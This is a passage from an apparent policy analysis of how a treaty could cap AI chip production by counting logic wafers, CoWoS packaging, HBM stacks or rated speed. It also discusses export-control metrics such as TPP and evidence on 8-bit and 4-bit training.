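A maker can also fit more transistors into the same area without a new process, because some kinds of circuit are denser than others. Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, calculates 98 million transistors per square millimetre for the H100 die and 126 million for AD102, an Nvidia graphics die made with the same process. He attributes the difference to the space the H100 uses for 64-bit arithmetic, matrix units and memory connections. The B200 die is about as dense as AD102, but it does less 16-bit arithmetic per transistor than the H100. Some of its extra transistors probably went into the link between the B200's two dies and into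 support for shorter number formats.

Nvidia has also devoted fewer circuits to calculations that AI developers need less. Scientific simulations use 64-bit precision. One H100 die performs about 30 trillion 64-bit operations per second outside its matrix units, while Nvidia's specification for Rubin gives 33 trillion for two dies, or little more than half the H100's speed per die. The drop is much larger for 8-bit whole numbers. The H100's single die performs 2,000 trillion of these operations per second, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference improvements* gives 250 trillion for both Rubin dies together.

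Electricity accounts for part of the rest. The power limit is 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200, or 500 per die, so the B200 gets its 14% from each die with less power. AgentWiki puts Rubin at between 1,800 and 2,300 watts, roughly twice as much per die as the B200. If that is right, some of Rubin's gain comes from running each die at higher power. Nvidia reports that the 350-watt version of the H100 delivers 65% of the performance of the 700-watt version across ten applications. Both versions use the same die, but the 700-watt version has twice the power and 18 more blocks switched on, which together raise its performance by about half.

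Improving yield adds to all of these gains, but usually on a different schedule. A new process tends to start with more defects and improve over its first few years, so the number of usable chips per wafer can rise even when the design stays the same.

### What the next processes offer

With the 3 nm process, Nvidia got up to 62% more transistors per die than in the B200, which is a rough measure of the gain from the process. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, is already in production, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 By The Numbers* (2026). The gains announced for its successors are smaller. TSMC (2025) announced that its A14 process, due in 2028, would fit over 20% more logic into the same area than N2. A14 would also run up to 15% faster at the same power or use up to 30% less power at the same speed. Chips made on the next process, A13, would take up 6% less area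 than on A14, according to TSMC (2026). Blackridge Research's *TSMC Unveils A13 Process Node at 2026 North America Technology Symposium* (2026) reports that A13 production will begin in 2029.

Together, the two steps make A13 about 28% denser than N2. N2 was due to enter volume production in late 2025, so density would rise by roughly 6% a year. From the V100 to Rubin, the number of transistors per die grew by up to 26% a year. The comparison is rough, since TSMC's figures describe logic circuits and Nvidia's counts cover everything on the die, but it suggests that new processes will weaken a wafer cap more slowly than they would have in the past. A larger share of any improvement would then have to come from chip design.

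### What a wafer cap has to define

A wafer cap needs a list of the manufacturing processes it covers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* counts wafers from TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm families, and the 5 nm family includes 4N and 4NP. If a treaty copied that list, chipmakers could switch to 7 nm without using any of their allowance. A wafer of 7 nm A100 dies has 31% of the speed of a wafer of 4N H100 dies, so about three uncapped wafers would replace one capped wafer. A newer 7 nm design would presumably do better than the A100, which dates from 2020. Adding 7 nm to the list would close most of this loophole, but inspectors would have more factories to watch. The list would also need regular additions, since TSMC customises processes for large customers and keeps introducing new processes.

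Most wafers made with advanced processes are not used for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, although they used over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If a treaty froze the total number of advanced wafers at that year's level, AI companies could outbid the makers of phone processors, so the cap would affect phone buyers long before it constrained AI developers. The number of AI wafers could grow about eightfold before reaching the cap.

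The cap therefore has to cover only wafers that carry AI dies, and inspectors have to know what is on each wafer. Production wafers normally carry copies of a single design, so inspectors who can examine the finished wafer or the masks (the patterns from which the factory prints a design) should be able to identify it. This brings back the problem of defining an AI chip, because AD102 also has matrix units but Nvidia sells it mainly for games.

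The treaty also has to settle which dies in a package count. Nvidia's specification lists 12 chips in a Rubin package. Eight are memory stacks, and the others appear to be two large dies that do the arithmetic and two small ones for connections. Memory is made on its own wafers, and adding those to the logic wafers would mix two very different products. The small logic dies are harder to leave out, because if only dies with matrix units count, a maker can move every other function onto uncounted dies and fill the counted ones with arithmetic units. But if every logic die counts, the treaty also has to decide whether to count the base die in each memory stack, which contains control circuits.

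Finally, the cap can apply to wafers that enter production or to the good dies that come out. Wafers entering production are easier to observe, and nobody has to decide whether a die with 114 working blocks is good. Makers also can't get around the cap by hiding usable dies among the rejects. But counting wafers that enter production lets a factory with a high yield produce more computing power under the same cap. A wafer of H100-sized dies gives 19 flawless dies at a yield of 30% and 45 at a yield of 71%. China, whose main AI foundry has low yields, would probably object to being allowed the same number of wafers as a more efficient rival.

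A count of good dies would treat these factories more equally, but it would depend on the maker's test records. Like any die quota, it would also count a small die the same as a large one. Wafer starts seem the better basis, perhaps with a larger allocation for countries whose factories are less efficient. Regulators would have to accept some delay, because a wafer takes months to pass through a factory and some wafers started in one year become chips in the next.

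### How chipmakers would respond

Nvidia stayed with a 5 nm-class process for the B200 in 2024, although TSMC was already producing 3 nm wafers. A wafer quota would make that choice expensive. At Epoch AI's estimate of $25,000 for an H100, a wafer with only 35 good dies yields chips worth almost $900,000. A company with more demand than its wafers could meet would pay a great deal for a process that raised the total speed of the chips from each wafer by a fifth. AI chips would probably move to new processes sooner.

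Makers would also try to get more computing capacity out of the area they have. They could remove more of the 64-bit circuits, as Nvidia has already begun to do, and move memory and connections to dies made with older processes that the cap doesn't cover. The H100 die has plenty to move, including 50 megabytes of fast memory in use and the circuits that control the HBM. Stacking the older dies under the arithmetic die would keep the distances between circuits short. The newest silicon would then hold almost nothing but matrix units.

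Smaller dies would help as well. At the invented defect rate used above, 91% of the 100 mm² dies on a wafer would be flawless, giving about 58,000 mm² of flawless silicon, compared with 28,000 mm² for H100-sized dies. The real advantage would be smaller, because makers already salvage partly faulty large dies and links between small dies take up space. Tirumala and Wong explain that Nvidia builds its dies as large as the printing machines allow because communication within a die is faster and uses less energy. Under a wafer quota, chipmakers would have to weigh those benefits against the silicon that large dies waste.

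Most of these changes, such as removing 64-bit circuits or moving memory off the die, can happen only once. Under a chip quota, by contrast, makers can keep raising speed by adding dies to each package for as long as power and cooling permit. The one-time changes could make gains per wafer in the first few years of a wafer cap larger than the historical trend predicts, and a regulator who based the quota on that trend would then set it too high.

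## Counting advanced packages and high-bandwidth memory

Regulators who cap logic wafers have to distinguish AI dies from phone processors made in the same factories. They could mostly avoid this by counting advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory instead, because AI chips use nearly all of the supply of both. Chipmakers have also struggled to get enough of either, so a cap on either would restrict production soon after it began. But newer chips get more computing power from the same amount of packaging, and usually from the same amount of memory, and some AI chips need neither.

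### How CoWoS joins logic to memory

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is also the order of the steps. TSMC starts with a silicon wafer that has wiring but no processors. Each rectangle on this wafer is an interposer, the shared base for one package, with fine wires across its surface and vertical connections through it. TSMC places tested logic dies and finished HBM stacks side by side on the interposers and attaches them with tiny solder bumps. After filling the gaps with resin, it thins the wafer from below to expose the vertical connections and cuts it into separate packages. It then mounts each package on a substrate, a larger base that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board.

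The interposer is needed mainly because of the memory. Each HBM stack in an H100 exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 wires at once. Conventional packaging can't make connections that dense, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

Attaching the dies to the wafer is the hard part, and a failed package is expensive because the maker loses a good logic die and all the memory beside it. Epoch AI estimates that the older version of CoWoS now yields 95% to 99%. Nvidia's two-die Blackwell chips needed a newer version, CoWoS-L, whose yields were lower until a change to the masks largely fixed the problem in late 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, a Blackwell chip also takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, and Rubin could take seven times as long.

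Specialist packaging companies such as Taiwan's ASE do some of this work. The market research firm TrendForce reports that TSMC sends them mainly products with simpler wiring, though some of these companies have begun attaching dies to wafers themselves. TSMC has five advanced packaging and test sites in Taiwan and plans two in Arizona, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that even the wafers TSMC makes in Arizona are still flown to Taiwan for packaging. For now, inspectors could therefore watch most of the world's advanced packaging in Taiwan.

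### How much packaging and memory there is

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures come from analysts. Epoch AI uses estimates of 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Estimates for 2026 disagree. In March, Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) cited an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000. Tom's Hardware later gave a figure of "over 106,000". Some of these may be averages for the year and others the rate at its end. An older forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper, was 88,000 for the end of 2026.

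TrendForce also reports 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at other packaging companies, which would leave TSMC with about 70% of the total. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month at TSMC in 2027, and Tom's Hardware gives a target of 227,000 for that year. A treaty that froze TSMC at its late-2025 rate would therefore leave it with about a third of the capacity analysts expect in 2027.

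HBM output is harder to establish, because the makers don't consistently report HBM sales separately, let alone the number of stacks or gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, including $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue in one quarter that year, about a fifth of the market, and Samsung sold nearly all the rest. By May 2026 all three had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reported that the shortage would probably last through 2027.

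A treaty that limits memory would also have to count the HBM stacks that chipmakers have already stockpiled. Chinese companies bought HBM heavily before American export controls took effect at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Samsung shipped them around 7 million stacks in that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 1.75 million of those chips, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents at 8 bits. Chipmakers who expected an HBM quota would have the same reason to stockpile before it took effect.

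### Whether they still limit production

Epoch AI argues that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025 because the chips used a much larger share of the supply of each than of advanced logic. It estimated how many chips the four largest designers made, calculated the logic wafers, packaging and memory those chips needed, and divided each amount by the world's supply. Its slightly revised results are 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, 90% of HBM and 10% of TSMC's advanced logic.

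Changes in share over time are better evidence of a shortage than a high share alone. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI companies would take most of it even in a glut. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next, then about 85% after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. So packaging seems to have been the limit first and memory afterwards. The 97% figure depends on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory, but SK Hynix and Micron had also sold all the HBM they could make that year.

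Both were still scarce in 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Investors cited by TrendForce in June estimated the shortfall at around 20% and expected it to halve by the end of the year. In October, TSMC's finance chief still described demand for CoWoS as strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

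Epoch AI's finding still looks right for 2025, but by 2026 all three inputs, including logic, were short. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3 nm capacity rose from around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 to between 160,000 and 175,000 in the second quarter, and customers were still queuing. TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it has reached its target, but on its October earnings call it announced one more 3 nm factory in Taiwan for 2028 and said it was converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm (张, *台积电法说会*, in Chinese).

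### The CoWoS wafer as a unit

Packages are growing, so fewer of them fit on each interposer wafer. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. One reticle is 858 mm², the largest area that a printing machine can expose at once. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 9.5 for 2027 and 14 for 2028, according to *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* in Tom's Hardware. The next table shows how many of each size would fit on a 300 mm wafer if the interposers were square and the whole wafer were usable.

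| Interposer size (reticles) | Area (mm²) | Packages per wafer | Share of wafer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4,719 | 10 | 67% |
| 9.5 | 8,151 | 5 | 58% |
| 14 | 12,012 | 3 | 51% |

An inspector who counted wafers would see the number of packages fall by 70% over two years but would learn little about computing power, because each package would hold far more silicon.

Existing chips give a better idea of the trend. Epoch AI calculates interposer size by adding the area of the logic dies to an 11 by 11 mm space for each HBM stack. On that basis, and ignoring the gaps between dies, an H100 needs about 1,540 mm², since it has room for six stacks but uses five, and a B200 needs about 2,600 mm². The B200 needs 1.7 times the interposer area and is 2.3 times as fast, so speed per CoWoS wafer rises by about 35%. Rubin's speed per CoWoS wafer would be up to 2.4 times the H100's if its main dies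 are the same size as the B200's. That is growth of about 24% a year over four years, compared with 19% for speed per logic wafer and 42% for speed per package.

The rate could rise, because TSMC plans to stack logic dies on top of one another, which adds computing capacity without using more interposer. Tom's Hardware reports TSMC's projection that a package in 2029 could hold 24 stacked compute dies, with 48 times as many transistors as a 2024 package with two dies on the older 7 nm process. Even a wafer that held only three of the new packages would carry almost five times as many transistors as one that held 30 of the old. The choice of baseline makes the gain look larger, since hardly anyone was making two-die 7 nm packages in 2024, but stacking would weaken a CoWoS cap even if the baseline were fairer.

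A CoWoS quota also needs a rule about what goes on the wafer, because not every chip that uses CoWoS is an AI chip. DonanımHaber notes that AMD uses it for its new Venice server processors, which are general-purpose chips. TSMC also won't make all the interposers itself. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make some for it in the United States, with production due to increase in the first half of 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Inspectors would therefore do better to count wafers when the dies are attached than when the blank interposers leave the factory.

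### Stacks, gigabytes or bandwidth

An HBM quota could count stacks, gigabytes of capacity, or bandwidth, the rate at which the memory supplies data. The table shows how much dense 16-bit speed Nvidia's chips have per unit of each. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the B200. The capacities for chips up to the B300 are the ones Epoch AI uses, and the other memory figures are Nvidia's ratings.

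| Chip | HBM stacks | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Trillion FLOP/s per stack | Trillion FLOP/s per GB | Trillion FLOP/s per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5 | 80 | 3.35 | 198 | 12.4 | 295 |
| H200 | 6 | 141 | 4.8 | 165 | 7.0 | 206 |
| B200 | 8 | 192 | 8 | 281 | 11.7 | 281 |
| B300 | 8 | 288 | 8 | 281 | 7.8 | 281 |
| Rubin | 8 | 288 | 22 | 500 | 13.9 | 182 |

Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory gives the loosest limit. Rubin has eight stacks where the H100 has five, and it is four times as fast, so speed per stack rose 2.5-fold in four years, or 26% a year. Meanwhile, memory makers more than doubled the capacity of a stack, from 16 GB to 36 GB, and quadrupled its bandwidth.

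Speed per gigabyte rose much less over the same period, by only 12%, but that is because the two end points happen to be similar, and it varied widely in between. If a regulator had set a gigabyte quota while Nvidia was selling H200s, the company could have gone back to the H100, which uses the same logic die, and delivered 76% more total speed under the quota. From the B300 to Rubin, speed per gigabyte rises 78%, because speed rose and memory capacity didn't. The increase also depends on the number format. At 8 bits, Rubin's speed per gigabyte is about 2.4 times the H100's.

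Bandwidth is the only unit for which Rubin delivers less 16-bit speed per unit than the H100 (38% less). A fixed bandwidth quota would therefore have allowed less 16-bit computing capacity by 2026, but more at 8 bits, where speed per unit of bandwidth rose by about a third. Bandwidth would also be the hardest unit to verify. An inspector can count memory stacks on an X-ray image and work out their capacity from the number and type of dies in each, but bandwidth depends on how fast the chip drives the memory, which makers can change late in development. Nvidia announced 13 TB/s for Rubin in March 2025 and 22 TB/s in January 2026, with memory capacity unchanged at 288 GB.

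All three counts would encourage makers to use less memory per chip. Cost already gives them a reason to, since HBM had reached 63% of spending on AI chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. So far they have paid for it because customers want it. Under a gigabyte quota, a maker of B300s could switch to the B200's smaller memory and sell 50% more chips. Total rated speed would also rise by 50%, though the chips would spend more of their time waiting for data.

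That loss of useful work is also the best argument for counting memory. Epoch AI estimates that in one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference is presumably due in part to better memory in newer chips. A cap on HBM would restrain some of that extra growth, which a cap on arithmetic speed would miss.

### Chips that avoid the count

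Koopmanschap and Barten argue for monitoring production partly because CoWoS has no current alternative "at comparable scale or yield". Intel is working on one called EMIB-T, which sets small silicon bridges into the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies instead of using a full interposer. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid expect Intel to have the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028, which would be about a sixth of the 260,000 that the same article gives for TSMC at the end of 2028. EMIB-T suits the custom chips of companies such as Google and Amazon, and a quota on CoWoS alone would send more of their orders to Intel.

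TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel, using a process called CoPoS. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production between 2028 and 2029, with Nvidia as the first customer. Panels waste less area at the edges, so a square panel 300 mm on a side would hold nine 9.5-reticle interposers instead of a wafer's five, though it has only 27% more area. A treaty that counted "wafers" would not cover panels, and one that treated a panel as a wafer would allow 80% more of these packages. Counting HBM avoids both problems, because the memory stacks are the same however a company joins them to the logic chips.

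Other chips also avoid HBM. Nvidia's L40S, a data-centre chip, has ordinary graphics memory and conventional packaging. Nvidia rates it at 362 trillion FLOP/s, or 37% of an H100. Three of them are therefore slightly faster than an H100 on paper, and would use none of an HBM or CoWoS quota. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a more powerful design, Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of graphics memory. It is for the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory traffic. Its advertised speed on 4-bit numbers is 60% of the full Rubin's. Each Qualcomm AI200 card has 768 GB of the kind of memory found in phones.

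Groq and Cerebras go further and keep the data on the logic die, where access is fastest but space is very limited. Groq's first chip holds 230 MB. A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes 70 GB, so storing it would take more than 300 of these chips but only one H100. Cerebras's newest wafer-sized processor holds 44 GB. Cerebras can train larger models by keeping their parameters in ordinary memory outside the processor and sending them in as needed.

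For most customers, chips without HBM are worse than HBM chips or suit only part of the work, which is why HBM chips dominate the market. An HBM quota would make the alternatives more competitive by raising the price of HBM chips only. Inference would probably move to the chips without HBM first, since several were built for it, and this would free HBM chips for training. A treaty that aimed to limit total computing power would have to count the chips without HBM against the quota as if they contained some, and the obvious basis for setting that amount is their speed.

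## Rating a chip by its peak arithmetic speed

A regulator who wants to count chips against a quota by speed must first choose which speed to use. Nvidia's ratings for a single H100 range from 33.5 trillion to 3,958 trillion operations per second, depending on how many bits represent each number, which circuits do the work and whether multiplications by zero count. These ratings are all theoretical peaks, and Epoch AI estimates that training runs typically achieve 20% to 70% of the peak.

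### How makers calculate the peak

Chipmakers calculate a chip's peak speed by multiplying its number of arithmetic units by the operations each unit can do per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. The H100 has 16,896 ordinary cores for 32-bit numbers. In one cycle, each core can multiply two numbers and add a third, which the industry counts as two operations. The *H100 white paper* lists a clock of 1.78 billion cycles per second, so the peak is 16,896 × 2 × 1.78 billion, or about 60 trillion operations per second.

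A data sheet from Nvidia (2024) also gives 60 trillion, but another Nvidia data sheet gives 67 trillion. With the same number of cores, the higher figure implies a clock of 1.98 billion cycles per second. The two ratings for the same product differ by 11% only because they are based on different clock speeds.

The H100 also has 528 matrix units. Each does 1,024 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers, so at 1.83 billion cycles per second they together reach 989 trillion operations per second. The ordinary cores reach only 134 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The table gives the H100's main peaks in trillions of operations per second.

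| Number format | Ordinary cores | Matrix units | Matrix units, with credit for skipped zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit (FP64) | 33.5 | 66.9 | none |
| 32-bit (FP32) | 66.9 | none | none |
| Shortened 32-bit (TF32) | none | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit (FP16 or BF16) | 134 | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | none | 1,979 | 3,958 |

### Shorter numbers

A floating-point number has one bit for its sign, a few for its size (the exponent) and the rest for its digits (the fraction). A 32-bit number has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, which has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, and BF16, which has 8 and 7. BF16 therefore has the range of a 32-bit number but much coarser steps. A 4-bit number has only 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it can take 15 values: zero, and 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 with either sign.

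Circuits for shorter numbers take up less silicon, and the chip can move more of the numbers through the same wires. In the H100's matrix units, speed doubles from TF32 to 16 bits and doubles again at 8 bits. Epoch AI found that, among AI chips released up to 2023, those with matrix units for shorter numbers were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 13 times as fast at 8 bits and 18 times as fast at 4 bits. It equates these gains with three to nine years of normal hardware progress.

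Fifteen values are too few to describe a neural network directly, so 4-bit formats add a scaling factor shared by a block of numbers. Suppose the largest number in a small block is 0.03. The chip can store a scaling factor of 0.005 for the block and record 0.03 as 6. Another number in the block, 0.011, becomes 2.2 when divided by the scaling factor. The chip rounds it to 2 and reads it back as 0.010, an error of 9%.

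In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share one 8-bit scale, which has to be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's version, has a finer scale for every 16 numbers, so it can fit each block more closely. Including the block scales, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5, though Nvidia advertises both as 4-bit.

### Skipping zeros

Nvidia's matrix units can also skip some multiplications by zero. Under a scheme called 2:4 structured sparsity, at least two of every four neighbouring numbers in one of the matrices must be zero. The chip stores the other two numbers and their positions, and multiplies only those two. This halves the calculation time. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, so the rated speed is twice the dense value.

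The data sheet gives the doubled figures. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and marks the figure with an asterisk. An official who copied it would rate the H100 at twice its dense speed. The figure 989 appears in the same table, but on the TF32 line, where it also includes skipped zeros. Nvidia's other sheet, which gives the lower 32-bit speed, rounds the two figures to 2,000 and 1,000. This rounding raises the rating by about 1%, which would reduce a quota of a million H100s by about 11,000 chips.

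### Nvidia's advertised gains at a fixed format

Chipmakers introduced shorter number formats and the skipping of zeros in different generations, so the advertised figures overstate how much the same arithmetic has sped up. In its H100 white paper, Nvidia rates the chip at three times the A100's speed when both use 16-bit numbers. The figure rises to six times when the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the A100 still uses 16-bit ones, because the shorter format doubles the H100's speed.

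The next table does the same for three generations. The headline figure is the fastest floating-point speed that Nvidia advertised for AI on each chip, including operations skipped because they involve zeros, where the chip supports this.

| Step | Gain in headline speed | Gain in dense 16-bit speed | Source of the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to A100 | × 5.0 | × 2.5 | Skipped zeros |
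| A100 to H100 | × 6.3 | × 3.2 | 8-bit numbers |
| H100 to B200 | × 4.5 | × 2.3 | 4-bit numbers |

From the V100 to the B200, headline speed rose 144-fold and dense 16-bit speed 18-fold. The remaining factor of eight comes from three doublings, one with each new chip generation. Circuits for the shorter number formats do take up silicon, but a regulator who compared headline speeds would overestimate the growth in 16-bit computing power by a factor of eight.

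Besides higher arithmetic speed, Nvidia claims that the H100 speeds up large language models by a factor of 30 and trains GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, up to four times as fast. The training figure compares clusters with different networks, so it can't be used to rate a single chip.

Rubin breaks the pattern of doubling, since its 8-bit speed of 17,500 trillion operations per second is more than four times its 16-bit speed of 4,000 trillion. Nvidia gives two 4-bit speeds, 35,000 trillion for training and 50,000 trillion for inference, where the chip can compress some of the data. Rubin is 1.8 times as fast as the B200 at 16 bits and 3.9 times as fast at 8 bits, so the choice of format matters much more than it did for earlier chips.

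### Total Processing Performance

American export controls deal with the different formats by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers. The exact formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and the factor of 2 counts each step as two operations. The H100's dense 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second already includes that factor, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The 8-bit figure is almost the same, at 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. If speed exactly doubles whenever the bit length halves, the rating doesn't change.

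The bureau adopted the formula after exporters complained that its previous rating relied on the word "operations", which had no consistent definition. Four rules accompany it:

- The speed is the highest one the maker claims in its brochures.
- If different formats give different results, the highest TPP counts.
- If the two numbers in a multiplication have different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length.
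- If a chip can skip zeros, only its dense speed counts.

An older American rating, MTOPS, also took operations on short numbers into account, and the government replaced it in 2006, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The export regulations still used TPP when CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters, checked them in August 2026.

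The definition is ambiguous in two places. It adds up "all processing units" on the chip, which, read literally, includes the H100's ordinary cores. The usual figure of 15,824 leaves them out, and including them would add about 2,140, or 14%. The length of an NVFP4 number is also debatable. Counting it as 4.5 bits instead of 4 would raise a chip's TPP in that format by an eighth.

Nvidia's B300 is a good test of the rule that the highest TPP counts. In Nvidia's eight-chip servers, it has the same dense 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the B200, but its dense 4-bit speed is 13,500 trillion instead of 9,000 trillion. The B200's TPP is 36,000 in all three formats. The B300's is also 36,000 at 16 and 8 bits, but 54,000 at 4 bits, so its official rating is 50% higher because of 4-bit speed alone. (With skipped zeros, both chips reach 18,000 trillion at 4 bits, so the sparse headline wouldn't show any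 gain.)

Rubin's TPP is 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 bits. At 4 bits it is either 140,000 or 200,000, depending on whether the inference speed counts as dense. This ambiguity matters for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose definition of an H100-equivalent gives a TPP of 15,824 as an alternative to the 16-bit speed. The two agree for an H100, but Rubin is worth 4.0 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed and at least 8.8 by TPP. (The treaty also gives 15,824 as the speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second. The numbers match only because there happen to be 16 chips and 16 bits.)

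### Performance density

The same export rule introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this area includes the whole logic die, with its fast memory, but excludes separate memory stacks. It also excludes dies made with older processes, generally those before 16 nm. An H100 has a density of 15,824/814, or 19.4. If the B200 and B300 each have 1,600 mm² of logic, their densities are about 22.5 and 34.

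Officials wanted to restrict slower data-centre chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers, without restricting old or consumer chips. Exporting a data-centre chip to China required an ordinary licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density was at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping chips in lower bands.

Nvidia's H20 shows how precisely a maker can design around such limits. It has the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with much of it switched off, and a dense 16-bit speed of 148 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density 2.9. One of the lower bands began at a TPP of 2,400 and the other at a density of 3.2, so the H20 fell just outside both. CSET explains that the 2022 controls also limited the speed of connections between chips, and Nvidia had already designed its Chinese products around that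 limit.

Density is more useful for checking compliance with a production cap than as the cap's unit. Multiplying it by the area of working logic dies gives total TPP, so inspectors could compare a maker's declared output with the wafers it used. A quota on density alone would not limit the amount of silicon, and makers could comply by leaving part of each die unused.

### Whether low-precision speed is useful

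Under TPP, an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one, and a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much. Whether that is fair depends on what developers can do with short numbers. Short numbers are harder to use in training, which makes many tiny adjustments to the model that rounding can wipe out. Epoch AI noted in its review of chips up to 2023 that training often used higher precision for accuracy.

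Large developers have since trained models with 8-bit arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 8 bits for most of the multiplications in training its V3 model, released in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active at a time, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To test the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, of about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, at both 8 and 16 bits on roughly a trillion tokens each. For each model, the loss, which is the prediction error that training tries to reduce, differed by less than 0.25% between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions.

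An 8-bit operation therefore did almost the same job as a 16-bit one, which suggests that half credit is too little. But developers don't necessarily get twice as many operations per second from the 8-bit format in practice, even though its rated peak is twice as high. Meta reported in April 2025 that it was training Llama 4 Behemoth in 8 bits at 390 trillion operations per second per chip, which is within the range of 380 to 430 trillion it had reported for Llama 3, trained in 16 bits on H100s. The comparison is rough, because Behemoth activates only part of its network for each token, and such models are harder to run efficiently.

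The best public test of 4-bit training is Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in NVFP4, its 4-bit format, and once in 8 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher towards the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 62.58%, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model. Of the layers that do the large multiplications, Nvidia had to keep the most sensitive, about a sixth, in 16 bits.

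Closing a loss gap of 1.5% may take a lot of extra training. In the same paper, Nvidia trained a model with 8 billion parameters in both 4-bit formats. Compared with 16-bit training, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 one. If each percentage point requires that much more data, closing a gap of 1.5% would take almost 60% more tokens. A chip that is twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 would then gain only about a quarter in effective training speed by using 4 bits. This estimate extrapolates from one small model, and since the test scores were nearly identical, a developer might not bother to close the gap.

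In 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Nvidia says it trained the model in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. That is good evidence that 4-bit training works beyond small experiments, though a single run doesn't measure the loss gap between 4-bit and higher-precision training. Nvidia sells the chips that contain the 4-bit circuits, so results from other developers would be more convincing.

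Four-bit numbers are easier to use for inference. When Nvidia converted DeepSeek's R1 model from 8-bit numbers to NVFP4 in 2025, scores on most of its benchmarks fell by no more than about one percentage point. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its 117 billion parameters already in MXFP4, so that the model fits on one 80 GB chip. On an H100, storing numbers in 4 bits saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic, because the chip has no circuits for 4-bit floating-point arithmetic and expands the numbers before multiplying them.

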